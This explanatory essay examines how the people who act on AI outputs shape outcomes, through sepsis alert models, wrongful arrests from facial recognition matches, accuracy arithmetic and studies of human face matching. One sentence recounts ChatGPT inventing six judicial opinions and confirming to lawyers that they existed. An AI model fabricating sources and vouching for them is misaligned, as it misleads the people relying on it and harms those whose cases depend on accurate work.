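# Operator competence as a safety variable that AI developers cannot see

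## Developers, deployers and operators, and what a developer can see

Many AI tools give advice that a person then acts on. Facial recognition software proposes candidates for the face in a photograph, and a detective decides whether to pursue one of them. A hospital's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises an alert, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. What happens to the suspect or patient depends partly on this operator, who has to give the tool usable input, believe it when it is right, and notice its mistakes. Operator competence is the skill, knowledge and working habits needed to do this well. Companies that build such tools mostly test them alone, on cases with known answers, and those tests don't measure operator competence.

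### Three roles

The developer is the organisation that builds the tool and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a police department or a hospital. The operator is the person who uses the tool or acts on its output. (Some AI companies call the deploying business the "operator", which is a different sense of the word.)

The roles can be fairly easy to see in a hospital. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a model that a vendor built and a large children's health system ran in two emergency departments. When a patient's score passed a threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians called a "sepsis huddle", a quick team discussion of the patient. The nurse is an operator, and so is a doctor in the huddle who never saw the alert.

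Deployers and operators are harder to tell apart in police work. In 2025, detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a bank fraud suspect, but their department had no facial recognition software. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a photo from a fake ID through their own software and passed on the result, a Tennessee woman named Angela Lipps. Fargo police wrongly had her arrested. Lipps is suing, but her complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), does not accuse the Fargo detective who requested the warrant of using the tool. Fargo has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December.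 West Fargo was therefore the deployer, but the operators worked in both departments.

### Benchmark accuracy and field outcome

Benchmark accuracy is how often the tool alone is right on a fixed set of test cases. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, announced in *Consecutive NIST Tests Confirm Superiority of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition Platform* that its algorithm had matched mugshots with 99.85% accuracy in a test on 12 million photos by the US standards institute NIST. The field outcome is what happens to the people affected once an operator acts on the output, and it can be bad even when benchmark accuracy is high.

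Some of the gap arises before any operator uses the model. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, reported an "area under the curve" of 76–83% for its sepsis model. That measure is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 50%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that researchers who checked nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine got 63%. The model alerted on almost one patient in five, and a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. Accuracy also varies between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several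 conditions.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects cases of this kind from education, software engineering, healthcare and law. About 40% of the completions from the coding assistant Copilot contained a recognised type of security weakness, regardless of its results on the usual tests. An algorithm that predicted healthcare costs well was used as if it predicted need, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same risk score. In a New York court case, ChatGPT invented six judicial opinions, and the lawyers relied on its confirmation that the cases existed.

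The list is useful because it spans several fields, which makes it hard to treat the gap as specific to policing or sepsis care. It is weak evidence for anything more detailed. The number of cases is given as 24 in the table's caption, 25 in the body of the paper and 28 in the abstract. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they selected the cases, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often deployments go wrong. The paper's stated subject is generative AI, but several entries, such as false alarms from intensive-care monitors, do not involve it. Two entries describe general concerns rather than deployments, including the concern that clinicians may trust AI recommendations too much. The row on Epic's sepsis model lists its performance under external validation as "high or reasonable", but according to the introduction the same model missed 67% of sepsis cases.

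Few of the cases isolate the operator's contribution. Insecure code is a fault in the tool, and when an algorithm predicts cost instead of need, the fault is in the target its builders chose. The New York lawyers are the clearest example of people who could have caught an error with a routine check and failed to do one. Finding out how much of a gap comes from operators requires measuring them separately.

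### What the operator adds or takes away

The acceptance rate is the share of the tool's correct outputs that the operator accepts. The catch rate is the share of its wrong outputs that the operator notices and corrects. Researchers often name the corresponding failures instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which lowers the catch rate, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which lowers the acceptance rate.

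Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself, lowers the catch rate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that imperfect decision aids lead people to make two kinds of mistake. They miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error), or they act on a wrong suggestion (a commission error). Both experts and novices made these mistakes, whether working alone or in teams. Parasuraman and Manzey traced the bias partly to attention, which also drives complacency, a related problem that appears when other tasks compete with watching the machine. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If so, a training course will not fix the catch rate, though it might still improve it.

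Now let p be the tool's accuracy, a the acceptance rate and c the catch rate. The final decision is right when the tool was right and the operator accepted its output, or when the tool was wrong and the operator corrected it:

accuracy of tool plus operator = p·a + (1 − p)·c

An operator who seems decent can still make results worse than the tool would produce alone. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, and its operator accepts 95% of its correct outputs and catches half of its errors. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275, which is below the tool's own 0.95. In 10,000 cases, the tool is right 9,500 times and wrong 500 times. The operator corrects 250 of the errors but rejects 475 of the correct answers, for a net loss of 225 correct answers.

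The operator adds accuracy only if the rescues outnumber the losses, that is, if (1 − p)·c is greater than p·(1 − a), or

c > p(1 − a)/(1 − p)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.95, so this operator would have to catch more than 95% of the tool's errors. When there are only two possible answers, the condition means that more than half of the operator's overrides must be right, and here only 250 of 725 were.

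The condition gets harder to meet as the tool improves, because the operator has more correct answers to spoil and fewer errors to catch. The table gives the catch rate an operator must exceed.

| Tool's accuracy p | a = 0.90 | a = 0.95 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | impossible | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | impossible | impossible | 0.99 |

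An operator who wrongly rejects one correct output in twenty cannot improve on a 99% accurate tool even by catching every single error.

Real people fall short of the condition with much weaker tools than that. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a model. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the model's overall verdict accepted 67.8% of its correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. By the formula, their accuracy was 61.8%, and at that acceptance rate they would have needed a catch rate of nearly 97% to match the model. Another group, who also saw explanations and separate verdicts on the photos and the specifications, reached 66.9%, largely because they agreed with the model more often. They accepted 77.4%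 of its correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of its wrong advice. The participants were ordinary buyers (the researchers excluded professional dealers), so the exact figures should not be applied to detectives or doctors.

An operator who becomes more trusting raises a and lowers c without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates people's general readiness to take advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad, and finds them lacking in both. In ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes, people whose first judgment differed from the AI's switched to correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time.

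Those two figures leave out every case where the person agreed with the AI from the start, so they are not a and c. If we assume that people who already agreed kept their answer, a rough conversion gives an acceptance rate of about 0.82, a catch rate of about 0.45, and a combined accuracy of about 0.74, against 0.77 for the AI alone. The combined accuracy is pooled across datasets, and in some of them people with advice were more accurate than the AI.

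People using a tool can also do worse than the tool alone but better than they would without it. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues found that weak, middling and strong performers all did better with it. A hospital that compares "doctor plus tool" with "doctor" can therefore correctly see a gain, while the developer, comparing "doctor plus tool" with the tool's benchmark score, sees a loss.

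The formula counts all errors alike, but they rarely do equal harm. If acting on a wrong face match does ten times the harm of dismissing a correct one, the break-even catch rate falls from 0.95 to 0.095, and the operator who looked like a liability is well worth having. If dismissing a correct output is the more harmful mistake, as it may be with a true sepsis alert, the break-even rate rises above 0.95 and soon exceeds 1, which no operator can reach.

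The formula also treats p as a property of the tool, even though the operator often supplies the input. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo's search included the surveillance photos. The search used only the fake ID, and MPR News quotes Zibolski as saying that the face on a fake ID may not be that of the person carrying it. The software may have found a good match for the picture it received, but a benchmark value of p does not account for searches that start from the wrong picture.

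### Why the developer cannot see the two rates

Calculating a and c requires three records for each case: the tool's output, what the operator did with it, and what the truth was. A developer may have part of the first, yet developers rely heavily on the other two. Clearview AI (2024) tells customers in its terms that search results are "indicative and should not be considered definitive", and it guarantees nothing about their accuracy. This leaves operators to check the results, and four obstacles keep the developer from seeing how they do it.

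Customers hold the data on how a product is used, but the developer's access to it differs from product to product and can be wider than the sales material suggests. In an early FAQ, Clearview AI assured police that only their own organisation's administrator could see a user's search history, yet its privacy policy allowed the company to collect search and login history. Even with that access, a developer cannot tell from a search log whether the detective believed the result.

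The software may also run where the developer cannot see it. A Clearview AI sales document listed an on-premise system, which runs on the customer's own machines. In other cases, an intermediary may run the searches. Fargo's police normally send their pictures to a state intelligence centre, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. When a developer supplies such a centre, the centre is its customer, but the detectives who get the results may work in any department in the state.

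The outcome also happens outside the tool, often months later and in another institution. Bank records cleared Lipps, and a face search would not have found them. Fargo police did not know for months that she was in custody; Zibolski told reporters that the jail had no easy way to notify them. If the deployer can miss the outcome, the developer is unlikely to see it. Hospitals keep better records, but treatment makes it harder to tell whether an alert was right. To judge Epic's model fairly, the Michigan researchers had to exclude alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened.

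Finally, the person who acts on a system's output may never have logged in to it. The Fargo detective and the doctor in the sepsis huddle are examples. A warning on the results screen or a training module tied to the account will not reach either of them. Asking the deployer's management may not help. Zibolski said that neither he nor his executives had known that West Fargo had a face recognition system, and BuzzFeed News had earlier found that police staff often tried Clearview without their superiors' knowledge.

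Outside researchers can slowly fill in some of this. Epic held 42% of the US acute-care hospital market in 2024, and its prediction tools are widely used. TechTarget reports that a team from Northwell Health searched the literature up to August 2025 for independent tests of these tools and found 22 studies covering 34 sites. The team said that nobody had systematically evaluated the tools' real-world performance before. An external validation compares a model's predictions with what happened to the patients. It gives a better estimate of how the model performs at each site but does not measure a or c.

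## How police operators turned false face matches into arrests

Police departments usually don't disclose how detectives use facial recognition results, but lawsuits over wrongful arrests bring out reports, emails and sworn testimony. These records help show how a false match leads to an arrest and who could have prevented it, though they are a poor guide to how often operators fail.

Much of the detail comes from people suing the police or from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represents several of them and wants the technology restricted. Their claims are allegations unless the police have admitted them or a court has ruled on them.

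### From probe image to arrest

In a typical investigation, seven steps lead from a photograph to an arrest. The account of the search comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon of Florida.

1. An officer obtains a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. It is often a frame from a security camera, and low resolution, shadow or a turned head makes the search less reliable.
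2. The software turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of the pictures in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Some products show it as a percentage, but a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person.
3. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, which can run to hundreds. At most one candidate is the person in the probe image. If that person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.
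4. Someone compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and picks one, or none.
5. Investigators look for corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the tool, such as bank records, fingerprints or proof of where the candidate was.
6. A witness may view a photo line-up, in which the candidate's picture appears among "fillers", pictures of people who had nothing to do with the crime.
7. An officer applies for an arrest warrant, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed the crime.

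A face recognition search returns lookalikes whether or not the culprit is in the database, and a bigger database tends to contain closer ones. The system that Florida's police forces share held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. A false match from a system of that size is likely to look a lot like the culprit, so the mistake is hard to see. An officer who compares the faces, or a witness who views a line-up, is judging the same resemblance that the software selected for, so only corroborating evidence adds new information.

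### Angela Lipps: the wrong picture

The search that led to Angela Lipps went wrong at the start because West Fargo police ran only the photo on a fake ID. Sottile reports for CNN in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the department used Clearview AI, which produced a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps.

Both departments had this result. West Fargo police, who were investigating a similar fraud, told MPR News they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo police took their case to prosecutors, and a judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025. Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. She got out on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer found the bank records that cleared her.

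Accounts differ on what Fargo police did to check the match. Police chief Zibolski told CNN that investigators had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI", but it is not clear what these were. In a letter about another arrest, the ACLU (2026) says that a Fargo detective thought a photo of Lipps looked like the suspect in security footage. That would be a comparison by eye, which does not corroborate the match. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had been in North Dakota.

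Zibolski later conceded part of this. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* quotes him saying there were steps "we overlooked" and calling the case "a big training issue". He also pointed out that the state's attorney's office had reviewed it. So a prosecutor and a judge also had the chance to question the match, and neither stopped the arrest.

The match may not account for all five months Lipps spent in jail. Fargo police said they could not determine whether she stayed in Tennessee so long because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email, sent on the day of her arrest, notifying North Dakota officials of it.

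### Kimberlee Williams: a name from an email list

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posing as account holders withdrew thousands of dollars from bank branches in three Maryland counties. An investigator at SunTrust bank sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, someone on the list ran the image through facial recognition and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The ACLU does not know who ran the search.

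The ACLU wrote to the police chief of Anne Arundel County, one of the three counties, as an advocate, but its letter attaches the memos and emails it quotes. The later ones don't mention that Williams's name came from facial recognition. On 3 March 2020 the bank's investigator told Montgomery County police that a reply to the alert had suggested Williams "using facial recognition software". Ten days later he told police in the other two counties only that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", a suspect in the earlier case. An Anne Arundel detective copied that phrase into her report.

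The detective made one check of her own. She compared the bank's pictures with photos from Williams's past arrests for writing bad cheques, and thought they showed the same woman. The detective's records connected Williams with Oklahoma and Ohio but not with Maryland. On 20 April a detective in Montgomery County, which also charged Williams, copied her on an email saying he was unsure how the bank had arrived at Williams and would need "a separate verification". The email came twelve days after the date on her application for charges but fourteen months before the arrest, which left plenty of time to act on it.

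In June 2021 Williams was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma when security staff checked her ID and found the warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in Maryland, before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Her Facebook posts from the time of the fraud showed her location as Oklahoma.

Yu and Wessler accuse Maryland police of having "concealed" their use of facial recognition from the court. The memos don't support this well for Anne Arundel County, whose detective seems not to have known about the search, though Montgomery County's police did know.

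### Jason Killinger: a match against a driving licence

Security guards stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023. The casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photo, and that the name on them was different from the banned man's. Richard Jager, a rookie police officer, arrested him for trespassing anyway.

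Jager already had evidence against the match, whereas the detectives in Fargo and Maryland would have had to look for it. He noticed the conflict and phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and settle the question with fingerprints. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes body-camera footage in which Jager suggests the correct explanation, telling Killinger that he could "have a doppelgänger running around". But Jager also said that the casino's system showed a 100% match, and he came to suspect that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicles department.

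This is a clear example of automation bias. Jager took the match as settled and assumed the licence was what needed explaining. The "100%" probably added to Jager's confidence, although no algorithm can be certain that two pictures show the same person.

### Robert Dillon: a score and a line-up

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A police officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. In the photos, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the probe image was one of these photos or another of no better quality.

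The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures to surrounding agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search. O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon's complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates there were or how they had scored, and did not warn that the result was only a lead. The quoted phrase means his lawyers do not yet have direct proof of these claims.

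According to the complaint, O'Connell then found several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime, though this is weak evidence by itself because he could have come in another car. When O'Connell phoned him, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon says O'Connell did not tell the judge any of this.

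O'Connell did have a witness, the manager. In January 2024 another officer showed her six photographs. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been at work that night but was too busy to follow what the man said to the girl, and more than two months had passed since then. Nobody showed the girl the photographs. The warrant application presented the manager's choice as agreeing with the face search, and a judge signed it. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

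The line-up probably added much less evidence than it seemed to. A face search finds a suspect who resembles the culprit, and police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the person the witness remembers than any of the fillers do.

The value of an identification depends on how much more likely the witness is to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent one 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect would look so much like the culprit that the witness would pick him 50% of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

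The ACLU's letter quotes support for this argument from a federal court in Michigan, which wrote in 2025 that when a photo line-up includes a false match, the witness is likely to select it. The letter also quotes Detroit's police chief, who said in 2023, after his department's third known wrongful arrest of this kind, that "it is possible to taint the photo lineup" in this way. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to tainted line-ups.

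### Officers who had not run the search

In all four cases, the officer who acted on the match had not run the search. West Fargo's police ran it in Lipps's case, a stranger on an email list in Williams's, a casino in Killinger's, and a sergeant at another agency in Dillon's. Even if a developer had trained all its direct customers, the training would not have reached any of the four officers.

Some information about the searches also never reached the people who received the results. Fargo's detectives did not know which picture West Fargo had searched. As far as the memos show, the Anne Arundel detective did not know that software was involved, so even a thorough course on facial recognition might not have made her suspicious. If Dillon is right, O'Connell received one name and one number from what may have been a long list.

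Training the direct customer could still have helped in two of the cases. West Fargo's staff could have sent the probe image with the name, and the Jacksonville sergeant could have left out the "93% match" and listed the other candidates. It is harder to see what a developer could have done for Williams, because nobody knows whose software produced her name. The supplier of the Peppermill's system is not publicly known either.

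### What the courts have said so far

Killinger's suit is mainly a test of whether a city is responsible for training its officers. To hold an American city liable for an officer's mistake, the person suing has to show that the city's own policy, or its neglect of training, caused the violation. In late March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the City of Reno as a defendant on this ground. The ruling lets him make the claim but does not decide whether the training was inadequate.

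According to the amended complaint, Jager took full responsibility in a deposition on 22 January 2026 and said that an arrest of this kind required corroboration, "and there was none". He also testified that Reno's officers customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification. City filings suggest that officers trusted the casino's system enough to ask the casino for help identifying suspects. Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* reports that, according to the suit, Reno still had no facial recognition policy on 2 April 2026.

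Jager has since attended a training session and says he would not make the same decision again. This is some evidence that training would have helped, though it is one officer's prediction about himself, made during a lawsuit. The Peppermill has settled with Killinger. In September, Burt reported that the ACLU and the Innocence Project were supporting Killinger (*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026). By October, the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

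Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who he says relied only on facial recognition. Unlike Reno's police, the Florence department had a written policy on face matches, which by Osorio's account allowed officers to use them only as leads.

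On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage of the case. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they have violated a clearly established right. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the complaint's facts are true, so the court has not yet found that Kilmer had only the match.

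Jacksonville Beach also had a leads-only rule. Officers were to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on search results. Dillon's lawyers argue that this left officers to guess what such a determination required, and that O'Connell could reasonably have thought a line-up was enough. If they are right, a rule that forbids arrests based on a match alone can still permit an arrest based on a match and a line-up that merely repeats the match.

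Lipps sued Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck on 15 September 2026. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) lists five counts, including malicious prosecution. According to Electric 94.9, the city denies all her allegations and has asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would prevent her from bringing the same claims again. The station's report mentions no ruling. The city's denial is compatible with Zibolski's admissions in March, because a police department can admit mistakes and deny that they broke the law. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Lipps "without prejudice", so they could still bring them back. Her lawyer says that nobody has formally cleared her.

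Neither Lipps nor Dillon is suing a software developer. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* lists the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared system, among the defendants, but the amended complaint of 13 July does not.

### Why the counts differ, and why they give no error rate

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler listed fourteen people whom US police had wrongfully arrested because of false face matches. Dillon's complaint counted fifteen in July. The extra person appears to be Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. Biometric Update called Killinger's arrest at least the twelfth, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at "over a dozen".

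Some of the disagreement comes from timing, since Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public and Christopher Gatlin's, in St Louis, took more than three. Other cases are public but missing from the lists. Police in Minnesota held Kylese Perryman for five days, although Minnesota Lawyer (2023) reports that he had forearm tattoos and the suspect did not. The ACLU of Minnesota helped bring his lawsuit, yet neither he nor Osorio is among the fourteen. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a fifty-dollar drug deal in 2015, is also missing. He maintained that the match was false but could not get the records he needed to challenge it. The ACLU counts only American cases, which leaves out Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested in Britain after a false match.

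These totals can't be turned into an error rate because the lists don't include the number of searches police ran or the number of arrests that followed. Killinger's case might eventually make it possible to calculate one for a single casino. Conneller (2026) reports in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* that Killinger wants the identities of 168 other people whom the casino's software allegedly flagged. If he gets them, somebody could check how many were correctly identified.

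The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in 2020, quotes the city's former police chief as saying that the technology alone would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". He was estimating what would happen if officers made no checks, and the figure depends on what counts as a misidentification. If a search returns 25 candidates and the culprit is one of them, 96% of the candidates are wrong, but a careful detective may still find the search useful.

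The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A false match that a detective dismisses after a phone call doesn't lead to a lawsuit, so the share of false matches that police catch can't be estimated from arrests. The people who prove their innocence often have an excellent alibi, such as living in another state. Someone who resembles the culprit, lives nearby and spent the evening alone would have much more trouble. Other false matches may therefore have been harder to catch than the known ones look in hindsight.

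### Whether to blame the investigators or the technology

Police leaders mostly blame the investigators. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered him a face match as probable cause. One of his own sergeants had reported the 93% match. The Pinellas sheriff's office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause based on a search result. Jacksonville Beach police said the state attorney made the decision to go ahead with a warrant.

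The ACLU puts more of the blame on the technology. Yu and Wessler write that false matches taint investigations by "tricking witnesses and police" into thinking they have found the culprit. They also criticise police for ignoring obvious contrary evidence, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But it affects the remedy, because better training might be enough if the trouble is careless detectives, but not if the tool misleads careful people too.

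Good evidence supports the police view in Fargo. Two departments had the same Clearview result, and only one pursued Lipps. West Fargo was working on a different incident, so the comparison isn't perfect, but clearly nobody had to seek a warrant because of the match. Killinger's arrest is also hard to excuse, given the licence. In several other cases, the person arrested looked physically different from the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller than the suspect.

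On the other hand, Lipps, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams would almost certainly never have become suspects without a face search. A detective who started with people near the scene would not have reached a crabber from the other end of Florida. The searches produced people who had no other tie to the crimes, and their resemblance to the culprits made the matches persuasive. Dillon's line-up is the best evidence for the ACLU's view, because the restaurant manager broke no policy and skipped no check when she picked the face that looked most like the man she remembered.

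Warnings do not seem to have solved the problem. The ACLU's letter says that in most of the known cases, police had been warned that a match was not enough and made the arrest anyway. It cites a January 2025 Washington Post investigation, *Arrested by AI: Police Ignore Standards After Facial Recognition Matches*. Officers who read a warning may also not pass it on. The ACLU of Ohio says that Clearview AI's results carry a disclaimer about their reliability, but that police in a Cleveland murder case got a search warrant without telling the judge that they had used facial recognition.

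Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that such cases are usually "a technology and people problem". That seems right for these four, though the balance between the two varies. Jager needed to trust a driving licence over a face match, and a short course might have taught him to. Fargo's detectives needed to ask which picture West Fargo police had searched. Training is much less likely to help a witness at a line-up, who has only her memory of a face to go on.

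## How accurately people check face matches

An operator reading a candidate list has both pictures on the screen and, unlike a witness at a line-up, doesn't have to remember a face, but the task is still hard. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, report that people often get 10–20% of comparisons wrong with good photographs of strangers, and commonly over 30% with pictures closer to those in real use. Face recognition software usually does much better.

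### What the NIST benchmarks measure

NIST tests developers' algorithms on large sets of photographs with known answers. Its one-to-many tests cover searches of a whole database, like those that police run. Patrick Grother of NIST distinguishes two kinds of system. A "lights out" system works without human review, so it needs a threshold, a similarity score below which it reports nobody. An "investigation" system has no threshold. Like most police searches, it always returns the most similar faces and leaves the decision to a person.

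For systems with a threshold, NIST measures two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a face. In investigation mode, every search returns faces, so a false positive rate would be meaningless, and the main measure is how often the right person ranks first.

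The best algorithms now match faces almost perfectly when the pictures are good. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one of 12 million people, but gave no error rates. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports one from a March 2025 test that compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. Even the algorithm in eleventh place put the right person first in 99.93% of searches for people who were in the database, so the ranking is of very little help to a police department choosing a product.

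Face recognition products still differ in accuracy on harder pictures. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk by a developer's representative at a NIST conference, said that some benchmarks had saturated, but that several algorithms were about 95% accurate when matching a frontal picture with a profile. NIST warns in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy falls in other conditions. Frames from a shop's security camera are very different from those mugshots.

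These NIST tests compare algorithms and involve no human operators. In investigation mode, an algorithm succeeds if the right face is first on the list, whether or not a detective would recognise it. The 99.93% figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. If the culprit isn't there, the operator has to reject every face on the list. Doing so could prevent most false arrests of this kind, but it doesn't affect the score.

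### How many candidates are innocent

Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces with software whose false match rate is one in a million, meaning that it wrongly matches two different people about once in every million comparisons. The search then produces about 10 innocent candidates. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time, and that the software finds them in 95% of those cases.

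Over 1,000 searches, the lists would contain about 10,000 innocent candidates and 475 culprits (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.95). The chance that a candidate drawn at random from all these lists is the right person is

475 / (475 + 10,000) ≈ 4.5%

So more than 95% of the candidates are innocent, even though the software makes only one false match in a million comparisons. At the same rate, a larger database the size of Florida's shared system, with 38.5 million pictures, would produce about 39 innocent candidates per search, and the share of correct candidates would fall from 4.5% to 1.2%.

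These inputs are only illustrative. Klare suggests that developers should now test at false match rates of one in ten million or lower, which would make the lists much shorter. But a system in investigation mode has no threshold, so its lists would not shrink. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. Two algorithms searched about 49 million pictures, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired driving licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it.

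The order of the list helps operators choose. With good pictures, a culprit who is in the database will nearly always be listed first. But if the culprit is in the database for only half of searches, the first candidate will be wrong in about half of them, however well the algorithm ranks candidates. When the culprit is missing, the operator has to recognize that none of the close lookalikes on the list is the right person.

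### Passport staff with real candidate lists

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues report what they describe as the first test of people on candidate lists like those in actual use. The lists came from the software that Australia's passport office used to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photos. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an earlier photo of the applicant. They shuffled the faces and asked participants to pick the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

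In a NIST test from that period, this software searched 1.6 million mugshots and placed the right face in its top eight results about 90% of the time. Students working from its lists were right in 45.1% of trials with adult faces, 41.1% with adolescents and 39.0% with children. Someone who answered every time that the face was absent from the list would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud.

White and colleagues then tested passport staff, with 18 seconds for each list. The 24 reviewers, who check such lists as part of processing applications, were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a group of 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1% because they chose the wrong person less often. When the applicant was on the list, they made about 20 percentage points fewer wrong picks than everyone else and answered "absent"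 about as often. They were also about 25 points better at rejecting lists without the applicant.

The software is part of the reason for these low scores. In older experiments, researchers chose the lookalikes for ten-face line-ups by hand, and participants made errors about 30% of the time. A search of a million faces finds much closer lookalikes than a researcher can. The long gap between photos, nearly ten years on average for adults, also made the applicants harder to find, but it can't explain why participants picked someone from so many lists that did not contain the applicant.

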